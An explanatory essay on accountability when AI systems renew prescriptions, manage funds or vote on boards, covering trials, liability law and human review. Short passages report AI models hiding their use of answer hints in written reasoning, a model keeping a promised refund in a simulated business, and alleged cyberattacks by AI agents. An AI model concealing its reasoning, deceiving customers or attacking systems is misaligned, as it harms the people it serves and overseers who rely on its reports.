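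Other states have moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but it may not make treatment decisions by itself or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines go up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed related restrictions the same year. The contrast with Utah is odd, because Doctronic's software may renew prescriptions there for sertraline and several other antidepressants, yet Illinois does not let software provide therapy for depression.

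There is some evidence that the Illinois ban could keep people from a treatment that helps. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. The 210 participants had depression or anxiety, or were at risk of an eating disorder. Half used the chatbot for four weeks while the others waited. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent in the Therabot group, considerably more than among those who waited. But staff watched the conversations and could step in, and the trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist. The result supports supervised trials of such chatbots, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a lonely teenager uses a general-purpose chatbot unsupervised. The Illinois law may not cover that chatbot anyway if its maker does not offer it as therapy.

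### What clinical studies have measured

The largest recent study of AI in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians made every decision, so the study supports using AI as an adviser but does not show how it would perform alone.

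Dan Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct comparison of software with doctors. They examined 461 online urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, where software from K Health questioned patients and suggested treatment before a doctor made the decision. Expert doctors rated the software's recommendations as optimal in 77 per cent of visits, against 67 per cent for the treating doctors' own. They judged 2.8 per cent of the software's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6 per cent of the treating doctors'. K Health was involved in the research, and urgent care is again the easier job. Even so, the doctors' rate of potentially harmful recommendations weakens the case for treating any error by software as disqualifying.

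Google's AMIE, a system for holding medical conversations, has been tested with actors and then with real patients. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, it consulted by text with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios, and specialists rated it above primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors were at a disadvantage, because few normally diagnose people by typing. In 2026 researchers tried it with 100 patients before their urgent-care appointments at an American academic medical centre. Doctors watching the chats never had to stop one, and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 per cent of cases. Its treatment plans were about as safe as the doctors' but less practical and less cost-effective. The study had no control group, and 100 patients are far too few to find a rare danger.

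These results depend on patients supplying the right information, which they often fail to do. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than the people without them. Some chatbot users left out important details, and others did not act on good suggestions.

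The chatbots in the Oxford study were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Doctronic's software also works through a fixed set of topics, which gives patients less opportunity to leave something out than an open conversation does. But the study gives a reason to distrust any test that feeds software a complete written case, as most medical benchmarks do. The woman with the ulcer knows that her stomach hurts but may not connect the pain to her blood thinner.

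These studies make it plausible that a good system could match a doctor on many routine decisions, but none of them let software renew prescriptions alone and then counted patients' strokes and bleeds. The best evidence on renewals still comes from Doctronic's first phase, which had a small sample and used company doctors.

### When the alternative is no doctor

Refusing to renew a prescription can be as dangerous as renewing it. If the woman stops taking her blood thinner because she cannot get an appointment, her risk of a stroke rises. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to 125,000 American deaths a year.

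AI renewals could not prevent all the deaths in that last number. People who skip their pills differ in many ways from people who take them, so some of those deaths would have happened anyway. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. But he included people who cannot afford the medicine, and a $4 renewal does not pay for the drug. Other patients forget their pills or stop taking them because of side effects.

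Whether the software does more good than harm depends heavily on who uses it. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests and wrongly renews 50 prescriptions that a doctor would have stopped. If one in 25 of those patients suffers serious harm, the software causes two cases. Suppose also that a fifth of the 10,000 would otherwise have run out of their drug, and that running out seriously harms one in 1,000. The software then prevents two cases, as many as it causes. If only one in 50 would have run out, it prevents 0.2 cases and still causes two. These rates are invented, but under any plausible rates we would still need to know how many users had another way to get their medicine.

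Some patients can keep getting their medication without a chatbot. In an emergency, a Utah pharmacist can supply 30 days of a drug, or the amount last dispensed, without contacting the prescriber. Doctors can also write year-long prescriptions for stable patients, and an American Medical Association article cited in Doctronic's own proposal estimates that this could save doctors two hours a day. However, the pharmacist's supply runs out, and year-long prescriptions don't help patients without a doctor.

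Utah could learn a lot by having the software also ask each patient what they would do that day if the service turned them down. The plan to record why patients refuse to share their medical records will not reveal this. If most said they would call their own doctor, the state would have little reason to let the software renew blood thinners by itself, but the case for it would be much stronger if many said they would stop taking the drug.

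## Accountability when an AI system decides

Accountability has four parts: explanation, compensation, sanction and removal. Suppose an AI system renews the 71-year-old woman's blood thinner, her ulcer bleeds, and she spends nine days in hospital. She will want to know why the prescription went through and who will pay for her losses. She may also want whoever was at fault to be penalized and barred from making such decisions about other patients.

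A doctor who runs her own practice can be held to all four. When software makes the decision, they are spread across the developer that builds the system, the company or clinic that deploys it, and sometimes a person who supervises it.

| | AI system | Developer | Deployer | Supervising human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A log, and reasons in plain words that may be wrong | How it trained and tested the system, but seldom why one decision came out as it did | Why it chose the system and what limits it set | What she checked, if she checked anything |
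| Compensation | None, because it owns nothing | Its own assets, unless its contracts pass the risk on | Its own assets and insurance | Usually her employer's or insurer's money |
| Sanction | None that would matter to it | Fines and lawsuits | Fines and loss of permission to operate | Discipline, loss of her licence and, rarely, prison |
| Removal | Its owner can switch it off, but copies may run elsewhere | Customers can change supplier | Clients can end the contract | Her employer can dismiss her |

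The software's own explanation is particularly hard to rely on. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions, then read the reasoning that AI models wrote. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better. People also invent reasons for their decisions, but a court can question a doctor under oath, compare her account with a colleague's and punish her for lying.

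### The argument from accountability

Many people conclude that AI systems should not hold professional roles at all. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone whose role gives them power over other people should be accountable for how they use it.
2. An AI system cannot be accountable, because nobody can punish it and it cannot pay.
3. No human or firm can fully stand in for it.
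4. So an AI system should not hold the role.

The requirement that power should come with accountability has well-known exceptions. In England, nobody can sue a judge over a decision made in court, and jurors never have to give reasons for a verdict. People accept this largely because an appeal court can correct mistakes. They need somebody to answer for the decision, even if the decision-maker does not. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that nobody else can answer for an AI system's decisions.

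Human professionals are also held accountable less often than the argument implies. Harvard researchers who studied 1984 records from New York hospitals found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence made a malpractice claim. It would be unfair to compare an AI system with a doctor who always explains her mistakes and compensates patients for them, because most injured patients never get that from a human.

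### An AI trustee with an insurance policy

In 1992 the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum imagined an AI trustee to examine whether a machine could be accountable. A trustee looks after property for someone else's benefit. Solum chose an easy case, a trust that may invest only in publicly traded securities and pays the income to named people.

The human trustee disappears in three stages. At first, a program places the orders, sends the payments and files the tax return, while the human makes the investment decisions and reviews the program's work. Later, the program becomes the better investor, and people who set up trusts begin to instruct the trustee to follow it. One human can then be the trustee of tens of thousands of trusts, signing the documents the program prepares and spending almost no time on each trust. Finally, somebody sets up a trust with no human trustee, to save the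 trustee's fee and avoid the risk that a human will steal the money or overrule a good decision.

Solum thought insurance could cover losses caused by an AI trustee's carelessness. The trustee would have no money of its own, but it might cost less to insure than a human. If a bug made it trade too often and run up brokers' fees, the insurer would compensate the beneficiaries, and compensation is the main purpose of liability for carelessness.

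Deliberate wrongdoing was harder to deal with, because insurance may not cover it and nobody can jail a program. Solum replied that his AI trustee was incapable of stealing, so there was nothing to deter. He was less confident about the other purposes of punishment. A program does not seem to deserve punishment, and switching one off would teach human trustees nothing about their duties.

Solum's reply about theft is weaker today. He assumed a program built only to carry out the trust, and admitted that a more complex one might break the law on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information from other AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to theft in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, when it promised a customer a refund and kept the money. Punishing the model would have achieved nothing, but a penalty might deter a firm from telling its software to do whatever it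 takes to maximise profit.

Insurance can also encourage care, because insurers charge more for dangerous systems. Suppose a company's software renews prescriptions for $4 each, and one renewal in 100,000 causes $500,000 of harm. If every injured patient claimed, the claims would average $5 per renewal, more than the company charges. If only 2 per cent claimed, they would average 10 cents, and the company would have little financial reason to make the software safer.

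Not every policy will cover such claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. A company that prescribes through software therefore needs specific cover, such as Doctronic's malpractice policy.

### What companies show

A court cannot jail an AI system, but it cannot jail a company either, and companies manage pension funds and serve as trustees. Fines work on companies because they have assets and because shareholders can lose money and executives can lose bonuses or jobs. Somebody then usually changes the procedure that went wrong. Solum suggested that the punishment of an AI system might similarly fall on its owners.

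Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself, which a court can seize and sell to pay the debt. This would not work for most software, because the owner of a seized copy can run another.

The people who make a company's decisions know that they could lose something if they decide badly. A fine on the owner of a prescribing system may persuade the owner to test it better, but the system will treat the next patient the same way it treated the last unless somebody changes it. Companies therefore show that a role-holder need not be someone a court can jail, but they give no reason to think that software could hold a role without a human or firm behind it that has something to lose.

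### Whether anyone is left to blame

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) gives the main reason for thinking that no human can be held responsible for what some machines do. He argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and could choose differently. This works well for ordinary products. If a man burns his house down with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. With machines that learn, both the user and the manufacturer have an excuse, because neither has enough of this control.

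One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from how people move around an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It also learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable however well it was built. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

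He also discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert could check every result and take responsibility for it, but places with enough experts to do that would not need the software. Utah faces the same difficulty with patients who use AI renewals because they have no doctor.

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who find them worrying.

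Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, there is no gap if we can trace the harm to a responsible human. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, it was a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny the gap in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that the harm may be blameless, and that otherwise people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame. In their view, the real problem is whether a machine's risks are morally acceptable.

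Tigard is probably right that some harm is nobody's fault. Doctors already prescribe drugs that occasionally injure patients in unforeseeable ways. But a company that cannot predict what its software will do still controls whether to use it on patients. Before treating the woman's bleed as an accident, someone needs to ask whether the company had tested the software enough to justify using it for blood thinners.

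In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne writes that Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks "we need not be too concerned about them". Königs points out that careless engineers and manufacturers remain blameworthy however autonomous their machine is. Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is. This settles very little, because we can't learn from a definition how much harm such gaps do or whether the benefits outweigh it.

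Champagne has a better objection, which is that a truly autonomous robot's decisions would be unconnected to anything its makers did, so even a very careful company could not prevent the harm. But he says nobody has built such a robot yet. The makers of a prescribing system choose its training data and write its instructions, and they can measure how often it makes mistakes. They can learn a lot about what it will do across 10,000 patients, even if they cannot predict what it will do for any one of them.

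#### Choices with no right answer

Danaher argues that a responsibility gap can be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option leaves some moral obligation unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may feel guilty whichever she chooses. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to bear that guilt, provided people did not blame whoever handed it the choice.

Danaher discusses an objection from Ezio Di Nucci, who thinks that hospital managers are just as responsible for dividing up resources if they let a machine do it. Danaher replies that handing over the decision can be justified even if the result is painful, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a choice with no right answer. He limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable.

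Most professional decisions fall outside those limits. Renewing the woman's drug was a mistake because a doctor who knew about her ulcer could have treated it and reconsidered the drug. If the software missed the ulcer, we have no reason to welcome nobody having to answer for it.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

Even if someone is responsible, the blame can fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When a complicated system fails, the human nearest to it takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

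During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control room had no direct gauge of how much cooling water was left. Operators had to judge from a separate tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters that helped to start the accident.

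In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while the software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame because she had been streaming a television show on her phone, but Uber had given her a job that consisted mostly of watching the car drive itself.

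The nearest human does not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and partly because investigators had already found the fault when the story became public. She chose famous accidents to illustrate a pattern, so her cases do not show how often people take undeserved blame, and they concern public blame more than legal liability. They do suggest that people are most likely to be blamed unfairly when they appeared able to intervene but lacked the information or time to do it well.

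A doctor who approves AI renewals from transcripts could easily be in that position, especially if she has to review hundreds a day. Utah has promised not to discipline doctors merely for being named on a renewal, which gives her some protection.

### How an injured person can claim

Courts and tribunals have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. When Moffatt tried to claim it, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024, found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does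 not bind other courts, but few are likely to accept the airline's argument.

#### Negligence

To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused her foreseeable harm. The makers of unpredictable software may still be liable because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* explains, courts ask only whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. One case it cites, *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, concerned a boy in Edinburgh who was burned in an explosion after a paraffin lamp fell down an open manhole. The House of Lords held in 1963 that the workmen's employer was liable because the boy's burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

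In practice, this removes much of Matthias's gap. A company that uses software to renew prescriptions for blood thinners can't predict which patient the software will get wrong, but it knows that a patient on the wrong dose or with an undetected ulcer may bleed.

American judges sometimes decide whether someone was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm it would have prevented, P, multiplied by the size of that harm, L. Skipping the precaution is careless if B < P × L. Suppose a company could pay a doctor $20 to review each renewal of a blood thinner prescription, and the reviews would prevent one $100,000 injury in every 2,000 renewals. P × L is then $50, so the company should have paid for the review. If the reviews would prevent only one injury in 20,000 renewals, P × L is $5, and the company was entitled to skip them.

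#### Employers and agents

An employer has to pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. A patient can therefore claim compensation from a clinic whose employee carelessly approved a prescription, without proving that the clinic's managers did anything wrong.

If a clinic replaces an employee with software, a patient could find it harder to get compensation for an identical mistake, simply because no human made it. An employer's liability for an employee's mistake depends on the employee having committed a wrong, and software can't commit one in law. The standard American summary of the law on agents treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. The patient must then show that the clinic itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the program.

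Courts may extend the law to cover decisions made by AI systems. In *Mobley v Workday*, an American case about software that screens job applicants, a federal judge in California in 2024 allowed a claim that the software's supplier had acted as the employers' agent to proceed, without deciding whether it was true. The alleged agent was the supplier, which is a legal person, rather than the software itself.

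#### Defective products

Product liability can help an injured person who cannot prove that anyone was careless. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date. If a country is late, its patients may have to rely on older rules until it adopts the new ones.

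The patient must still prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but the directive makes both easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The court must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market when judging whether it is defective. The maker of Matthias's lift could not avoid liability simply by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings.

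The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost on a bad investment. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make carelessness involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

American law also makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims go ahead against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI over faults in the app's design.

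#### Liability without a defect

Legislators could go further and make deployers pay for any harm their AI agents cause, even if nobody was careless and the software wasn't defective. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that, without better ways to manage and insure the risk, this could stop companies from using agents at all. The paper promotes its own system for registering agents, and the case for that system is stronger if the existing tools seem inadequate. For a narrow service such as prescription renewals, an insurer would know what the software does and could estimate the risk from a record of past harm.

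Governments can also sue developers without waiting for an injured customer. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks by the company's AI agents, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the state wins, the case could show how much care a developer owes to people who never bought its product.

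### The wrong renewal, step by step

Suppose the three-post system handles the woman's request in Utah under the same terms as Doctronic. The programme has reached its final phase, doctors review only a sample of renewals, and hers is not in the sample. The mistake could happen in two ways. The software might never ask about stomach pain, or it might ask, receive the answer "just a bit of indigestion", and treat it as unimportant.

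**Who explains?** If the question was missing, the clinicians who approved the list can say why they left it out, and a lawyer can challenge their reasons. It is harder to explain why the software didn't act on her indigestion. The log would show what she said and what the software did next. Engineers could also rerun the conversation 1,000 times and might find that the software renewed the prescription in 940 of the runs. This test, which nobody could run on a doctor, would help show whether the mistake was likely to happen again, but it would not tell the woman why the software didn't act on what she said.

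The company's malpractice insurer should pay if she can prove her case. That would be easier if the AI system never asked the question, because asking would have taken almost no effort. If it asked but ignored her answer, she would need an expert to testify that a reasonable doctor would have asked more about the indigestion. In either case, the company could argue that her own doctor would have renewed the drug too, or that stopping it would have put her at risk of a stroke.

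Even a good case may not be worth bringing. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, would pay most of her hospital bill and could reclaim its money from any settlement. If her remaining losses came to $40,000 and the expert witnesses cost $30,000, few lawyers would take the case for a share of the award. She might accept a small settlement and promise not to discuss it, and then the public would never hear an explanation.

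Probably nobody would be disciplined. The software has no licence, and the agreement protects the doctor named on the prescription, who never saw the request. In the programme's first phase, a doctor would have had to approve the renewal, and the licensing division could perhaps still have disciplined her if she had read the transcript carelessly. Utah could end or suspend its agreement with the company, but it might hesitate, after one injury, to close a service that thousands of people use.

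The company could add a question about stomach pain that same evening, which would help every later patient. The state usually achieves less by disciplining one doctor. But no individual would have to answer to the licensing division for letting the software renew this drug without a doctor's review. The woman may reasonably feel that the company has fixed its product without anyone admitting that they treated her badly.

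Utah could fix much of this by requiring the company to name a licensed doctor who approves the software's rules for blood thinners and can suspend those renewals. The doctor would answer to the licensing board if the rules were careless or she ignored signs of danger. She would have control over what she answered for, unlike a doctor whose name merely appears on the prescription. British financial regulators already hold senior managers accountable in a similar way. This would largely answer the objection that nobody can be held accountable in the software's place, although the doctor still could not explain every decision it made.

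### A bad trade

Accountability for a bad trade is simpler if the trade breaks the fund's mandate. Suppose the system that manages the teachers' £500 million puts 5 per cent of the fund into one company, when the limit is 2 per cent, and the company fails. The fund has lost £25 million, of which £15 million came from exceeding the limit. The trustees can dismiss the investment firm and claim that £15 million from it. The records will show the purchase, and the trustees don't have to prove why the software bought the shares or that anyone was careless.

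Proving a claim is much harder if the fund loses a third of its value without breaking the mandate. A loss does not prove carelessness, because a careful human manager can also lose money in a bad year. The trustees would have to show that the firm tested or supervised the software badly, or that no competent manager would have made those trades. The EU directive on products would not help, because the loss is purely financial. Even if the trustees win, a firm with £20 million in assets and insurance can't repay £167 million.

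Solum discussed a famous example of a trust that required its trustee to buy Imperial Russian government bonds, an instruction that became absurd after the revolution, when the new government refused to honour them. A human trustee would have known to stop, but an AI trustee might have gone on buying because the price was so low. If the teachers' system did something similar, the firm would have to explain why nobody had noticed such a basic change and stopped the system.

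Sanctions work better in finance than in Utah's renewal programme, because regulators can fine both the firm and, in Britain, the senior manager responsible. They work less well for offences that depend on intention. In the United States, a trader commits a crime if she tries to mislead other traders about demand by placing orders she means to cancel. If software learns to do the same and nobody at the firm intended or noticed it, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. The regulator could still punish the firm for poor supervision, but usually less severely than for deliberate fraud.

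### A bad merger

The eight human directors on the manufacturing company's board remain accountable for their own votes because, as Bana and Julka explain, relying on software does not relieve them of their duties. But they may not have to pay anything if the merger fails. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a meeting of about two hours, without properly informing themselves of its value. The next year the state allowed companies to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, and most large companies have done so. Careless directors are therefore held accountable mostly by having to explain themselves to shareholders and perhaps by losing their seats.

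The AI director is therefore less accountable than its human colleagues, but by less than the argument from accountability suggests. It can't pay damages for a careless vote, but they probably won't either. Shareholders can remove it, although it has no reputation to lose. The larger difference is that shareholders can ask a human director what she knew about the rival and whom she spoke to before the meeting, and sue her if she secretly stood to gain. If the software's supplier also worked for the rival, any disloyalty would be the supplier's, and the supplier owes the company only what its contract requires.

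This matters most if the human directors split four to four and the AI system's vote decides the merger. Each of the four directors in favour can explain her own vote and truthfully say that it was not enough to approve the deal. The four who opposed it did what they could. Shareholders could fairly blame everyone who agreed, possibly years earlier, to give the system a vote, and this may include some directors who voted against the merger. They would also have a simpler remedy in Delaware, where only a natural person can be a director. They could ask a court to disregard the ninth vote, which would leave a tie and mean that the board never approved the merger. They would need to act before the companies combined, because a court would find it very difficult to separate them afterwards.

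## Whether a human who must approve is really deciding

The usual way to use an AI system without losing accountability is to let the software do the work and have a human approve the result. In Utah, for example, doctors must approve the prescription renewals for Doctronic's first 250 patients. An investment firm could have an employee release every trade that its software proposes for the teachers' fund. Formally, the software's decisions are then subject to prior approval, but if the reviewer approves whatever the software proposes, it is deciding alone, and her signature mainly makes her the person to blame.

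A review is meaningful if the reviewer is likely to notice when the software is wrong and able to change the result. She needs time, information, competence, the power to disagree and some incentive to use it. A doctor checking the 71-year-old woman's blood thinner needs enough time to read the conversation and some information from outside it. She also has to know when an ulcer makes the drug dangerous, and be able to stop the renewal without a manager's consent. If the company pays her by the case and asks for written reasons only when she refuses, she has an incentive to approve, because approving is quicker and so earns her more per hour.

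A high approval rate doesn't show whether she is reviewing properly, just as SKAI's votes in favour of nearly everything proved very little. The company could find out by mixing in test cases it knows are wrong. If it planted 50 dangerous renewals and she caught 25, the true share of such cases she catches would probably be between 36 and 64 per cent. The company would also have to check how often she stopped safe renewals.

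### What the law asks of the human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

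In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it cited trade secrecy in declining to reveal how it weighted the information, and said its clients made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Without this ruling, the agency could have denied making any decision, and the bank could not have explained the score.

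A European clinic whose doctors approved nearly everything its software proposed could face a similar argument, although the judgment sets no minimum for how often a reviewer must disagree. British law's rules on *Automated individual decision-making* now treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Both laws protect individuals whose personal data an organisation uses, so they probably wouldn't apply to a merger vote or the sale of a pension fund's bonds.

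The EU's AI Act also regulates the design of the system. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this will achieve much. The duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, but the deployer controls some of the causes of the bias, such as how work is organised. It is also hard to prove that a reviewer was biased when nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

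These duties do not apply yet. For systems in the act's list of sensitive uses, a recent amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm VdA gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products. The list includes uses in education, asylum and criminal justice, but not board votes or portfolio management. Medical software is more likely to come under the rules for products.

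California's rule is narrower. Under SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or other health professional may decide that treatment is not medically necessary, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). On a California State Senate page, the bill's author described it as covering decisions to deny, delay or modify care. An insurer's software can therefore still approve a claim without a doctor. This makes sense for insurance, where the harm to patients usually comes from wrong refusals. A rule for renewing blood thinners would also have to cover approvals, since a wrong approval could kill someone.

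### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

These laws assume that adding a human makes decisions better. Whether it does depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. The errors she misses make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all decisions, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − *e*)*w*. Together they give:

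final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose the software is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the reviewer catches half of its errors but overturns 2 per cent of its correct decisions. In 10,000 renewals, the software makes 200 errors and she corrects 100 of them, but she also overturns 196 of the 9,800 correct decisions. That leaves 296 errors, or 2.96 per cent, so her review has increased the number of errors by almost half.

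Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong decisions than she overturns correct ones, which means *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. With these figures, she would have to overturn fewer than about 1 per cent of the correct decisions, or catch more than 98 per cent of the wrong ones. If the software were wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would cut errors from 20 per cent to 11.6 per cent. A reviewer who is very useful with a poor system can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if she works as well as before.

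The numbers are illustrative, but wrongly overturning 2 per cent of correct decisions is not an extreme assumption. In about 6 per cent of the renewals that Doctronic's software recommended, a first doctor raised questions and a second found the renewal appropriate. This is a rough guide, because questioning a renewal is milder than refusing it.

The formula's biggest weakness is that it counts every error equally. Suppose all 200 of the software's mistakes are dangerous renewals, while the reviewer's 196 mistakes only delay safe ones. She prevents 100 dangerous renewals but causes 196 delays, which is worthwhile if a dangerous renewal does more than about twice as much harm as a delay. With blood thinners, a dangerous renewal may do hundreds of times as much harm, provided that somebody resolves the delay before the patient runs out of pills.

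The formula also treats the three rates as fixed, but a reviewer who has seen 300 correct renewals in a row may pay less attention to the next one, so *c* can fall as the software improves. The reviewer's presence may also change *e*, because a company that expects a doctor to catch mistakes might release its software earlier.

### What happens when people and AI work together

The largest reviews find that people usually do better with AI than without it, but that a human and an AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than humans alone and 0.23 lower than the better of the human and the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's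 input, much as a reviewer does.

The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When humans were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a human lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the combination 69 per cent. On the birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

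Most of these experiments predated the spread of chatbots, but an update found the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents gather and analyse experiments on generative AI, yielding 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although that finding is exploratory.

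The comparison slightly disadvantages the human-AI combinations, because chance helps determine whether the human or the AI looks better in a small experiment. The agents may also have misread some papers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies support the same conclusion, which makes it hard to assume that a human reviewer will always improve on a good system.

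#### Doctors with a chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

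The physicians had access to an AI system that did better than they did on this test, but they gained almost nothing from it. The trial did not establish why. The physicians may have stuck to their first impressions, or they may have asked poor questions, whereas the researchers had carefully refined their instructions for testing GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that the model should diagnose patients by itself, because doctors had already collected and summarised the facts. The trial also tested physicians asking a chatbot for advice, which differs from approving a decision that software has already made.

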